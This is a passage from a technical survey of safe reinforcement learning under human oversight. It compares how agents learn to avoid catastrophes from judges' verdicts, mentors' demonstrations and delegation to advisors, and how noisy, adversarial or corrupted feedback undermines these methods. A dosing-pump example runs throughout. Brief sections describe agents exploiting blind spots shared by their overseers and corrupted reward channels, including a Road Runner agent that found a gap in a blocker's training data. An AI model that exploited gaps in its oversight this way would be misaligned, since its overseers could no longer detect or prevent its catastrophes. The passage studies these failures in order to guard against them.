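Suppose the pump can measure doses to a hundredth of a unit, and the limit on the total of three consecutive doses could be any multiple of 0.01 from 0 to 6. That makes 601 candidate rules. The first question is whether a dose of 2 is safe after 0,0. If the judge passes it, the second is whether a dose of 2 is safe after 0,2. The answers leave about 200 possible limits, and repeatedly halving that range finds the right one in at most eight more questions. Ten verdicts are therefore enough to determine the rule for every state, and the pump never has to give an unsafe dose to reach the states in question.

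The obvious way to collect verdicts is to pursue reward, ask whenever the agent meets an uncertain state, and fall back on the safe policy there. Bennett and colleagues see two problems with this. The agent may rarely reach the states that would settle the disagreement, and its changing behaviour makes the number of questions hard to bound. SABRE looks for uncertain states on purpose:

1. It considers only policies that are safe under every remaining rule.
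2. It gives itself a reward for reaching the region of disagreement, and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a policy that gets there.
3. It runs this policy for a batch of episodes and asks about every uncertain action in the states it saw.

After several repetitions, SABRE has used the verdicts to identify more policies as safe, and it starts again with the larger set. It does this H times for episodes of H steps, since each round extends its knowledge by roughly one more step of any safe policy. It optimises the real reward only after the last round.

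With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of verdicts is at most of order

A · H² · log(1/ε) · log(1/δ) · d_Π · d_θ² · d_VC

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. A is the number of actions, and ε is how far the final policy may fall short of the best safe one. d_VC measures the richness of the set of rules and is at most the base-2 logarithm of their number. d_Π is the number of policies needed to cover the states that safe policies visit. The number of episodes grows at least as fast as H⁴/ε. A tenfold reduction in ε therefore takes at least ten times as many episodes, but adds only a fixed number of verdicts.

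The remaining factor, d_θ, measures how slowly the region of disagreement shrinks as the remaining candidates get closer to the true rule. It can make the bound too large to be useful. Suppose exactly one of the pump's 59,049 possible ten-dose histories is catastrophic, and it could be any of them. Each "harmless" verdict then eliminates only one candidate, so the learner may need 59,048 verdicts, even though d_VC is at most 16. If all the histories are equally likely, d_θ is about 30,000. For the pump with the unknown limit, the learner needs only ten verdicts because each verdict about one state also settles many others.

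Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a five-step task with four actions, in which one path gave little reward but revealed the safety rule quickly. SABRE took that path first. Over 7,000 episodes, it learned a policy about as good as that of an algorithm that ignored safety, took no unsafe action, and asked the judge about roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it met. The true rule was among SABRE's candidates by design, and the judge never erred, so SABRE didn't have to repeat questions to average out mistakes.

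### Learning from real mistakes

A designer with neither a safe policy nor a list of rules can still use fewer verdicts, but the learner then makes real mistakes. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes an algorithm called RLSF that tries out a policy, collects labels on some of its runs, improves the policy and repeats. An evaluator divides each selected run into segments and labels a segment unsafe if at least one of its steps is unsafe. RLSF gives every step the label of its segment. It then treats a step as unsafe if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

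An unsafe step never occurs in a safe segment, so a learner with enough correct labels can err only by classifying safe steps as unsafe. This error can be severe when most segments are unsafe. Almost every random run of fifty doses contains an overdose, so a pump trained with one label per run would learn to avoid nearly every dose. Chirra and colleagues labelled single steps in a simulated driving task because the untrained policy was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe.

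RLSF needs fewer verdicts because it shows the evaluator only runs that contain enough new states. Queries automatically become rarer as the agent's behaviour settles. In a comparison of selection methods, RLSF used about 1,950 queries on average and did better than methods that picked 2,000 runs at random or by the model's uncertainty. But it would query an unfamiliar state even if earlier verdicts had already settled it. It also doesn't count new actions in familiar states, so once the evaluator had seen all nine states of the pump's memory, the first dose of 1 after 2,2 would not trigger a query.

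In a task where a simulated robot had to stay within a boundary, the trained policy still broke the rule in 1.9% of steps. A robot with a different body learned the same task from the verdicts already collected. It broke the rule in 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% for one trained on the true rule, but earned less reward. A script supplied all the verdicts, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with people.

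Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, accept that an agent will make catastrophic mistakes and aim only to prevent it from repeating them. After each action the agent receives a verdict, and it stores every pair of state and action judged catastrophic in a table. A shield then blocks the agent from repeating any pair in the table. If several agents share the table, each is also kept from repeating the others' mistakes.

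The strength of this guarantee depends on what counts as the same mistake. With its nine-state memory, the pump has four bad pairs, so pumps that share a table and treat patients one at a time can cause at most four overdoses. If the state is the whole history, there are 2,642 ways to give the first overdose at exactly the tenth dose, and the shield would have to learn each one separately. A neural network trained on the table could generalise to new mistakes, but Shperberg and colleagues warn that it might also let the agent repeat old ones.

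They assume that states are discrete, that the table fits in memory and that the verdict identifies the action that made the catastrophe unavoidable. For the pump with a minimum dose, the judge must therefore condemn the second 2, even though no overdose has occurred by then. They suggest that a simulator or accident investigators could trace the cause after the event.

In the experiments, an agent crossed a grid in which some squares might contain lava, and each arrangement of lava counted as a separate source of mistakes. The agent with the shield learned the best route and never repeated a mistake. Every other method repeated at least one within 200 episodes. The only agents that made fewer mistakes had learned almost never to move. Ten agents with a shared table found the best route about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables.

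RLSF and the shield allow real catastrophes while they learn, so Christiano's protocol would end at the first catastrophe. The hardening loop and SABRE cause none if their assumptions hold. Random checking and the bandit scheme are harmless only if the tests take place in a simulation or on paper.

| Method | Question to the judge | Number of verdicts | Main assumptions | Real catastrophes while learning |
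|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening loop | Is this imagined transcript catastrophic? | Exponential in the length of the episode | Some policy is safe in every environment, and A learns well in all of them | None |
| Random checking | Was this history catastrophic? | About 3/p to certify a rate below p | Histories are independent and typical of real use | Possible outside a simulation |
| Bandit scheme | How risky is this arm in this situation? | Grows with a², whatever the tolerance | The guess contains a grain of truth, and some arm has no risk | Possible outside a simulation |
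| SABRE | Is this action safe in a state already visited? | Grows with H² and log(1/ε) | The true rule is a candidate, and the learner knows a safe policy | None |
| RLSF | Does this segment contain an unsafe step? | About 1,950 on average in one comparison | The labels are correct and cover every relevant step | Yes |
| Shield | Was the last action catastrophic? | One per action | States are discrete, and the verdict identifies the true cause | Yes, each at most once |

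## Asking for a safe action instead of a verdict

A judge tells the learner whether something was or would be catastrophic. When the learner asks a mentor for help, the mentor instead shows the action they would take in the current situation, before the learner acts.

Suppose the pump has just given 2,2 and asks a doctor for the next dose, and she answers 0. The pump now has a safe dose, but it hasn't learned that 1 and 2 would both have caused an overdose, because she might have preferred to give less. After 0,2 she might answer 1, and the pump would not learn that 2 is also safe.

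If only one of 1,000 possible actions is safe, a single demonstration reveals it, while a learner with a judge may need 999 verdicts. But demonstrations can be useless for finding a rule. A doctor who always gives a dose of 1 never shows whether the limit on the total of three doses is 3, 4, 5 or 6. Bennett and colleagues' learner could find that limit with three verdicts. A pump that copies this doctor is safe but gets less reward than it could.

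Unlike Christiano's judge, a mentor has to be available while the agent works, so a theory of mentors has to show that requests for help become rare.

### The chance of getting through

In Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper on online learning, the agent observes an input xₜ at each step and then either chooses an action yₜ or asks the mentor. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, and the agent's objective is the product of these payoffs.

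The agent never observes these payoffs. Someone who survives a risky step does not learn how large the risk was. The agent can learn about danger only from what the mentor does.

Versions of the paper define regret differently. The published one compares logarithms. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, the regret is

log[μ₁(x₁, m(x₁)) · … · μ_T(x_T, m(x_T))] − log[μ₁(x₁, y₁) · … · μ_T(x_T, y_T)]

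Under the logarithmic definition, a regret of 0.01 means that the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 99% of the mentor's, and an agent that is certain to fail has infinite regret. The earlier definition subtracts one chance from the other, so it can make that agent look almost as safe as a bad mentor.

Even with logarithms, an agent that matches a dangerous mentor is dangerous. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid the application without one.

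### Local generalization

If the agent never sees the same input twice, it needs some way to apply an old answer to a new situation. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that for some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The left side is the change in safety if the agent, facing x, copies what the mentor did at x′. The right side is L times the distance between the two inputs. For example, if a doctor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably also safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location.

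A sharp limit on the pump's doses can violate this assumption. Suppose doses can be any multiple of 0.01, the input is the last two doses, and the limit on the sum of three doses is exactly 4. After doses of 0 and 2, the doctor gives 2. If the pump copies that dose after 0.01 and 2, the sum is 4.01, so the payoff falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.01. L must then be at least 100, and if doses can vary continuously, no L is large enough. If the chance of harm instead rises by one percentage point for each hundredth of a unit above 4, an L of about 1.4 is enough.

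Plaut and colleagues reply that a good encoding would put situations on opposite sides of such a cliff far apart, even if their raw measurements are close. The agent only has to measure how far the current input is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about, and doesn't need to know the encoding or L. But whoever builds the distance measure still has to know roughly where the cliffs are.

### Why a few questions are not enough

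Local generalization alone doesn't make the problem solvable. In the proof, inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. Plaut and colleagues divide the range into f equal sections and toss a coin to decide which action is right in each. The right action always has a payoff of 1. The wrong action's payoff is 1 at the edges of the section and falls linearly to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle.

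Since both actions are harmless at the edges of each section, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about the right action in any other. Where the agent has never asked, it can only guess, and it is wrong half the time. Each wrong action adds L/4f to the regret on average, so the regret over T steps is about LT/8f.

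If there are too few sections, the agent can ask about all of them. If there are as many sections as steps, each mistake does so little harm that the regret stays near L/8. For an agent that asks Q questions, the proof therefore uses about √(QT) sections, much as the proof of Theorem E.3 does.

With L = 1, a million steps and 1,000 questions, there are again about 31,600 sections. The worst possible mistake adds a risk of only 0.0016%, but the regret is about 4, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%, compared with 100% for the mentor. With 100 million steps and 10,000 questions, the agent's chance falls to about four in a million. In general, the worst-case regret is at least of order L√(T/(Q + 1)), which grows without limit whenever Q grows more slowly than T.

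Theorem E.3 (E.2 in the published version) showed that an agent can also fail when the mentor's rule is a simple interval but neighbouring inputs may need opposite actions. In the coin-toss construction, neighbouring inputs are similarly safe, but the mentor's rule is as complicated as the coin tosses. A positive result therefore has to assume both a simple rule and local generalization, or find substitutes for them.

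### Learning the mentor's rule

One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension of a class of policies, which is the largest number of inputs on which the policies can produce every possible assignment of two actions. Rules of the form "take action 1 above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule assigns action 1 to the lower of two inputs and action 0 to the higher. The coin-toss rules have a VC dimension of f, which grows with the length of the run.

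A finite VC dimension is enough for the theorem if the inputs are random and not too concentrated. An adversary may choose the distribution of the inputs at each step, but no set of inputs may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. If the adversary can choose each input exactly, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force the best learner to make. This number is infinite for thresholds, because the adversary can always pick an input between the highest known 0 and the lowest known 1.

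The algorithm uses Hedge, a standard method that keeps a weight on each of a finite list of candidate policies. At each step:

1. With probability p = 1/√(εT), the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the candidates that disagree with the answer.
2. Otherwise, it draws a candidate at random according to the weights, and that candidate proposes an action.
3. If the agent has no stored example of the mentor taking the proposed action within a distance of ε^(1/n), it asks the mentor and stores the answer. Otherwise, it takes the action.

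Here n is the number of dimensions of the input, and the agent chooses ε. Hedge limits the number of mistakes to roughly Tε. The distance test limits the loss from each mistake to L·ε^(1/n), because the mentor took the same action on a nearby input. The product of these two limits bounds the regret. At the first step the agent has no examples, so it always asks, and therefore avoids having to choose between Kosoy's two environments.

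With two actions and ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)), Plaut and colleagues obtain these rates, up to logarithms and constants:

regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))

questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

For a million steps and n = 1, ε is 0.0001. The agent asks at random on one step in ten, or about 100,000 times. It makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001·L to its regret, for a total of 0.01·L. With n = 10, it asks the mentor on about 720,000 of the million steps, and the guarantee is still weak, with a regret of about 0.52·L. Reducing that regret to 0.01·L would take 10⁴² steps.

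Total regret can shrink as runs get longer, even though an agent can't undo a risk it has already taken. This is possible because the agent chooses its settings for the planned length of the run. For a longer run, it applies a stricter distance test from the first step, and it can still ask on a smaller share of steps.

The agent never sees the payoffs and acts on the mentor's answers instead, so the same behaviour satisfies the bound for every payoff function that meets the assumptions. Nobody has to write down what counts as a catastrophe, which the function C requires. If one doctor worries about overdoses and another about withdrawal, the pump is nearly as safe as its mentor by both standards, provided that local generalization holds for both.

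Computation is a serious obstacle because the agent has to go through the whole list of candidate policies at every step, and the list may need up to (41/ε)^d policies for a class of VC dimension d. With ε = 0.0001, that is 410,000 policies for d = 1 and about 10⁵⁶ for d = 10.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

In their 2026 paper, Plaut and colleagues study agents that must also earn reward. The environment can have infinitely many states and contain traps, and the agent gets no resets. They now define regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and act independently. If the mentor reaches heaven and the agent reaches hell, the agent's regret is T − 1.

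The proof consists of three reductions, which start from an ordinary learning algorithm and adapt it to harder problems.

1. The ordinary algorithm learns the correct action after every step. The new one asks with probability k/T and learns only from those steps. If the ordinary algorithm has a regret of at most R(k) after k steps, the new one has at most (T/k)·R(k) after T steps.
2. The second reduction adds the distance test, so that each remaining mistake adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe. In this paper, ε is the distance itself.
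3. The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. It shows that the regret in total reward is at most T + 1 times the regret in avoiding catastrophe, measured as a sum of payoffs.

With suitable settings, both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms and constants. For a million steps, that is about 32,000 for n = 1 and 534,000 for n = 10. Since the reward per step is at most 1, the regret is about 3% of the maximum reward for n = 1 and 53% for n = 10. This algorithm asks fewer questions than the one from 2025 but takes more risk. For n = 1, its regret in avoiding catastrophe is about 0.03·L, compared with 0.01·L for the 2025 algorithm.

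In the third reduction, the theorem applies only to algorithms that do nearly as well as the mentor under every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. A pump that gives only 0s may look like a counterexample, because it never causes an overdose but earns nothing. The theorem doesn't cover this pump, because some of those payoff functions treat neglect of the patient as the catastrophe, and the pump does badly under them.

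Plaut and colleagues make this precise by splitting the regret into two parts. Action-based regret compares the agent's actions with the mentor's in the states the agent reaches. It is small because the agent rarely departs from what the mentor would do. State-based regret compares the states the agent reaches with those the mentor would have reached, assuming the mentor's actions follow in both cases.

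State-based regret is also small. For any set of states and any later time, we can define an action's payoff as the chance of being in that set at that time if the mentor takes over immediately after the action. The total payoff the agent loses through its mistakes then equals the mentor's chance of being in the set minus the agent's. Local generalization holds for this payoff function if it holds for the transitions between states, so the bound applies and the loss is at most some small r. The agent is therefore nearly as likely as the mentor to be in any group of good states at any time, and it loses at most r in expected reward per step, or rT over T steps.

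The guarantee is relative to the mentor. If the doctor always gives 1, the theorem guarantees that the pump will do about as well as one that always gives 1, although repeating 2, 2, 0 would earn more.

### Delegating to a sane advisor

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning has a more ambitious standard, because it compares the agent with the best policy. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, an advisor acts, and the agent observes the action and the result. The advisor must be ε-sane, which means two things:

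- The advisor never takes an action that loses long-run value, such as one that leads into a trap.
- In every state, the advisor takes a long-run optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

A sane advisor can still give poor advice. If an agent repeatedly chooses between two harmless options that give rewards of 0 and 1, even an advisor who picks at random is sane for any ε below 1/2. An agent that always delegates to this advisor averages a reward of 1/2 per step. To approach the best policy, which gets 1 per step, the agent has to stop relying on the advisor.

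The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. It learns by posterior sampling, drawing one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, following the best policy for that hypothesis for an interval, and then drawing again. It updates its beliefs as it acts and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent considers the action safe, since a sane advisor never takes an unsafe one. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

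The number of delegations is limited because the agent learns from each one. Suppose that under the sampled hypothesis the advisor takes the proposed action with probability at least ε, while under another hypothesis the advisor never takes it. Both hypotheses have probability at least η, so watching the advisor gives the agent information of order ηε on average. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

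With ten hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, this is about 2,300 delegations, ignoring constants, however long the run lasts. The risk is that the agent discards the true hypothesis, which has a probability of at most η(N − 1), or 9% in this example. Reducing η to 0.001 lowers this bound to 0.9% but raises the number of delegations to 23,000.

Kosoy discounts a reward n steps ahead by a factor of γⁿ, which gives the agent an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Normalized regret, which lies between 0 and 1, is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). With a horizon of a million steps, these expressions are about 0.03 and 32. The agent needs so few delegations because one observation can rule out hypotheses about every state, whereas an answer to Plaut and colleagues' distance test covers only nearby inputs.

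The constants are much less favourable. Suppose there are ten hypotheses, three actions, an ε of 0.1 and recoverable mistakes that cost about one step's reward. The regret bound then contains a factor of about 88, as well as a constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified. For a horizon of a million steps, the bound is 2.8, which guarantees nothing because the regret can't exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take a horizon of about 6 × 10¹⁵ steps.

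### When waiting is dangerous

A sane advisor never loses long-run value. If a catastrophe is already on its way, every wasted step loses some of that value, so a sane advisor would have to respond perfectly. An extension of Kosoy's theorem relaxes this requirement for dangerous states, where the catastrophe is still a threat. In these states, each step may carry a small chance δ of permanent loss, and the advisor may make a bad mistake with probability up to δ. The advisor must still take the best action with some minimum probability, and must be fully sane once the danger is over.

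In one example, someone has to enter a secret code of n binary digits. Each step adds or deletes a digit and carries a chance δ of disaster. Once n digits have been entered, confirming the code ends the danger for good if it is right and causes the disaster if it is wrong. The advisor adds and deletes digits at random, but recognises the right code when it appears. The advisor then confirms it with probability ε and otherwise deletes a digit, and confirms a wrong code only with probability δ.

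Let n be 40 and δ be 1/n⁵, or about one in 100 million. An advisor working alone needs on the order of 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, and is almost certain to meet disaster first. Someone who knew the code would need 41 steps, with about a four in ten million chance of disaster.

The agent doesn't know the code, but it has a list of N candidates that includes the right one. It can enter candidates and watch how the advisor reacts. If N stays fixed while n grows, and the horizon is of order n⁶ steps, the agent's chance of disaster is at most of order n^(−1/4), so it tends to 0, while the advisor's tends to 1.

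The agent averts a catastrophe that its overseer could not, but n^(−1/4) is still 0.4 when n is 40, and it reaches 0.01 only when n is 100 million. Much of the agent's advantage also comes from the list. The agent searches only N codes while the advisor searches all possible codes, so someone must already have narrowed the possibilities correctly.

The danger must also be slow enough. If the best policy needs τ steps on average to end the danger, the regret bound is of order δ · τ^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(−3/4) in the most relevant cases. With a horizon of a million steps and τ = 10, the bound reaches 1 when δ is about one in 56,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a catastrophe that strikes faster than that.

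### How far the assumptions hold

| | Plaut and colleagues (2026) | Kosoy (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of comparison | The mentor | The best policy |
| Helper | May be imperfect | Never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action |
| Prior knowledge | A class of policies that includes the mentor's | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth |
| States | Infinitely many, with a measure of distance | Finitely many |
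| Requests for help in a million steps, ignoring constants | 32,000 for n = 1, 534,000 for n = 10 | 32 |

An imperfect mentor weakens Plaut and colleagues' guarantee only gradually, because the agent still comes close to the mentor's record.

Kosoy's original theorem is less robust to advisor errors. Suppose the advisor makes a fatal slip once in a million delegations. If the agent's hypotheses give the slip a positive probability, its test counts the fatal action as safe, because the advisor might take it. If they give the slip zero probability, the agent rejects the true hypothesis the first time it observes one. The extension for dangerous states tolerates rare slips, but only until the danger is over.

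The mentor's policy must also be in the class of policies the agent considers. Suppose the doctor takes the patient's age into account but none of the candidate policies do, so the best candidate disagrees with her on 1% of inputs. In the earlier example with a million steps and n = 1, Hedge then makes about 10,000 mistakes instead of 100. The distance test still ensures that each mistake adds at most 0.0001·L to the regret, but the total can reach about L. If L is 1, the pump's chance of avoiding catastrophe could be as low as 37% of the doctor's.

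The 2026 result depends even more on this assumption. Without it, typical algorithms have regret of about √T even when they are given every correct action, and Plaut and colleagues note that their chain of reductions then no longer gives sublinear regret.

A finite list of hypotheses has a similar weakness. It must contain the truth, and adding hypotheses to make that more likely raises the regret bound. Apart from a logarithmic factor, Kosoy's bound grows with N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so a list ten times as long makes it about 32 times as large. Plaut and colleagues can work with infinitely many policies and states, but the number of questions their agent asks approaches the number of steps as n grows. They suggest that recorded demonstrations could reduce the number of questions, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

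They also assume that the agent can measure distances perfectly, and so recognise every unfamiliar situation. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tests how well agents can tell when to ask for help. The experiments use CoinRun, a video game in which the agent is meant to reach a coin but may learn a different goal that matches the intended one only during training. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but the methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked only after mistakes had occurred. Further investigation suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all. A distance test on such a state would never prompt the agent to ask when only the coin had moved, because the measured distance would be zero.

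## When the judge makes mistakes

Bennett and colleagues' learner discards a candidate rule as soon as one verdict contradicts it, so a single mistaken verdict can permanently remove the true rule. In the pump example, the candidate rules limit the total of any three consecutive doses to a whole number from 0 to 6, and the true limit is 4. If the judge wrongly passes a dose of 1 after 2,2, the pump rules out every limit below 5 and starts giving patients 2,2,1. If the judge instead wrongly condemns a dose of 2 after 0,2, the pump settles on a limit of 3. Nobody gets an overdose, but the most a six-dose episode can earn falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

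### False negatives and false positives

A false negative, like the wrongly passed dose, permits a catastrophe. Even a low rate of false negatives is dangerous if the learner searches everything the judge passes for the highest reward. Of the 729 possible six-dose runs, 78 deliver more than 8 units, and all 78 contain an overdose. Suppose the judge condemns no harmless run but has an independent 1% chance of passing each harmful one, and always gives the same answer about the same run. The chance that it passes at least one of the 78 is 1 − 0.99⁷⁸, or about 54%. If it does, that run scores higher than any safe one, so the learner will choose it and overdose every patient.

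False positives shrink the set of permitted policies. Suppose the pump again gets one of three blood pressure readings before each dose, so that one policy can produce 3⁶ = 729 different transcripts in six doses. If the judge wrongly condemns each harmless transcript with probability 0.1%, a perfectly safe policy avoids every false alarm with probability 0.999⁷²⁹, or about 48%. With twenty doses, the judge wrongly condemns about 3.5 million transcripts, and a learner that chooses from a list of a thousand safe policies will almost certainly have none left. Only a policy that changed its doses to suit the judge's mistakes could still be permitted. Christiano's hardening loop, which stops when the judge condemns nothing, would therefore not stop at any ordinary policy.

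The rarer catastrophes are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. With one catastrophe per million histories and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the judge condemns about 1,000 harmless histories for each catastrophic one, even if it never misses a catastrophe. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in a million. A doctor who reviews a thousand false alarms for each overdose may start to dismiss them, and a learner that trains on the condemned histories learns mostly from harmless ones mislabeled as catastrophic.

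Choosing the histories well also lowers the share of alarms that are false. If the designers guess the danger well enough that one in ten submitted histories is catastrophic, the same judge raises about 9 false alarms for every 1,000 real ones.

### Four kinds of error

Average error rates leave out where the errors fall and whether they recur. The mildest model is random classification noise, in which each verdict flips independently with the same probability η, below one half. A candidate rule that is wrong about a fraction r of histories then disagrees with the noisy verdicts on a fraction

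r(1 − η) + (1 − r)η = η + (1 − 2η)r

The true rule has r = 0 and therefore the lowest expected disagreement. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that this noise keeps the candidates in their true order, so a learner can still choose the rule with the fewest disagreements. The learner needs more verdicts, however, because the noise multiplies the gaps between candidates by 1 − 2η. The number needed to detect a given gap grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 1.6 for an error rate η of 10%, 25 for 40% and 2,500 for 49%.

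A doctor is more likely to err on a borderline case than on 2,2,2. Massart noise allows the flip probability to vary between histories, as long as it stays below one half by a fixed margin. Tsybakov noise lets that margin vanish near the boundary, provided that few histories lie there. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, settled a question that had been open for twenty years by finding the best possible rate for this case. After n verdicts, the excess error over the best rule is of order

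(d/n)^(1/(2 − α))

apart from a term for the confidence level. Here d is the VC dimension of the candidate rules, and α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when fewer histories are close to a coin toss. With d = 1 and ignoring constants, an excess error of one in a million takes about a billion verdicts if α is 0.5. The number approaches a million as α nears 1, and a trillion as α nears 0.

The assumption that borderline histories are rare may hold for the training data but fail once the agent acts. The best pump keeps the total of every three doses at exactly 4, so nearly all its histories lie on the boundary, where the doctor's verdicts are least reliable.

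Adversarial errors do more damage because the adversary can choose where to put them. Diochnos shows that if chance decides which labels the adversary may falsify, learning is statistically no harder than with random flips. But the paper also gives an example where an adversary allowed a modest amount of tampering makes the same kind of learner choose a catastrophically bad rule. Something similar can happen to the pump. Suppose it has a million labelled doses, of which only 100 bring the three-dose total to 5 and none to 6. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, about 90 of those 100 are still correct, and a limit of 4 fits best. If an adversary flips 51 of the 100 instead, a limit of 5 fits better, although 99.99% of all the labels are correct.

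In the malicious noise model, the adversary can replace whole examples, including both the history and the verdict. A learner that must keep its error to at most ε can then tolerate only a noise rate of order ε, according to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025). This is because if two rules differ on a small fraction of histories, an adversary who controls a similar fraction of the examples can make the data look the same whichever rule is true. To be wrong about only one history in a million, the learner can therefore tolerate only about one malicious example in a million.

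A judge with a fixed blind spot always passes certain catastrophic histories. More data can't correct this, because the learner can't tell these verdicts from correct ones. Agnostic learning doesn't assume that any candidate fits the data perfectly, but it still guarantees only a rule that fits the judge's verdicts nearly as well as possible, so the rule copies the blind spot.

### Five judges and one blind spot

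Independent errors largely disappear in a majority vote. If five judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong when three, four or all five of them are:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The vote reduces the error rate from 10% to about 0.9%. With 21 such judges, the error rate is a little over one in a million.

Now suppose that each judge is still wrong 10% of the time, but that this includes 1% of histories that all of them misjudge. A majority of five judges is then wrong 1.6% of the time, and adding more judges cannot bring the rate below 1%.

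Let B be the set of catastrophic histories that every judge passes. A run that enters B contains a catastrophe, so the lifetime risk is at least the chance of entering B. If the chance of entering at each step, given that the agent has not done so before, is at least b, then over T steps

P(at least one catastrophe) ≥ 1 − (1 − b)ᵀ

Neither the number of judges nor the number of times the learner asks them appears in this bound. If b is one in a million and T = 100,000, the floor is about 9.5%.

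The verdicts give the agent no reason to lower b, because it would receive the same verdicts if the histories in B were harmless. If these histories also bring high rewards, training makes them more likely. For example, the Road Runner agent found a corner of the screen that was missing from the Blocker's training data. Something other than the verdicts has to keep the agent out of B, such as a mentor who never goes there.

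### The corrupt reward channel

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar argument about indistinguishable worlds to show how little an agent can learn if errors can take any form. In its Markov decision process, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent observes a reward determined by a corruption function. The model covers sensor faults, programming errors and supervisors whom the agent has influenced.

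Every such world has a mirror world, in which a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r instead, and the corruption function reverses the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it acts the same way in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds sum to t. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove a no-free-lunch theorem: if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

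"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a house robot that gets full reward in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. Without further information, the robot can't tell whether to distrust the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes. Similarly, a judge who is always right and one who is always wrong can give the same verdicts when the facts are opposite, so a verdict carries information only if there are limits on how the judge can err.

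Limiting the number of errors does not by itself prevent large losses. Everitt and colleagues construct problems in which at most two states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. An agent that maximises observed reward can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, it loses 99% of the reward. For almost any prior beliefs, an agent that reasons about corruption and maximises expected true reward can do just as badly. It settles in a state whose observed reward it considers the best sign of a high true reward, but that state may be corrupt.

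The agent can do much better if it can also learn a state's reward while in other states, for example by asking a person in the kitchen about the shower. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence that a corrupt state's high reward is false. If at most q states give false information and the agent can observe a state's reward from more than 2q others, the majority of those observations must be correct. A single observation is enough if it comes from a state known to be reliable, such as the laboratory. When one of these conditions holds for every state, the agent can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time, and its average regret tends to zero.

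This works because the error depends on where the agent is when it asks. If doctors on five wards read the same pump log and at most two wards have faulty screens, the majority is right. If all five doctors learned from a textbook that leaves out a drug interaction, they will misjudge the log in the same way on every ward. Everitt and colleagues say that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions from faulty sensors.

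Without richer feedback, an agent can protect itself by optimising less. Their quantilising agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Under the assumptions above, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states qualify. If a fraction c of all states is corrupt, the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most c/(1 − δ). The best choice is δ = 1 − √c, which limits the average regret per step to

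1 − (1 − √c)²

With 0.1% of states corrupt, the quantilising agent can lose about 0.06, whereas agents that maximise reward can lose almost everything. But the quantilising agent still has up to a 3.2% chance of picking a corrupt state. If corrupt states are catastrophic, reducing that chance to one in a million would require at most one state in a trillion to be corrupt.

In the proofs for decoupled feedback and for quantilisation, the agent also explores by walking at random through an environment without traps. A pump that explored this way would give every possible overdose before it started choosing doses.

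*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) shows that an agent can detect corrupt states and still learn the best policy if the corruption is "spiky" enough, meaning that false rewards stand out from the rewards around them. This suits a broken sensor better than the pump, where one more unit turns a harmless run into an overdose, so a correct verdict also stands out from those around it.

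### Regret that grows with the corruption

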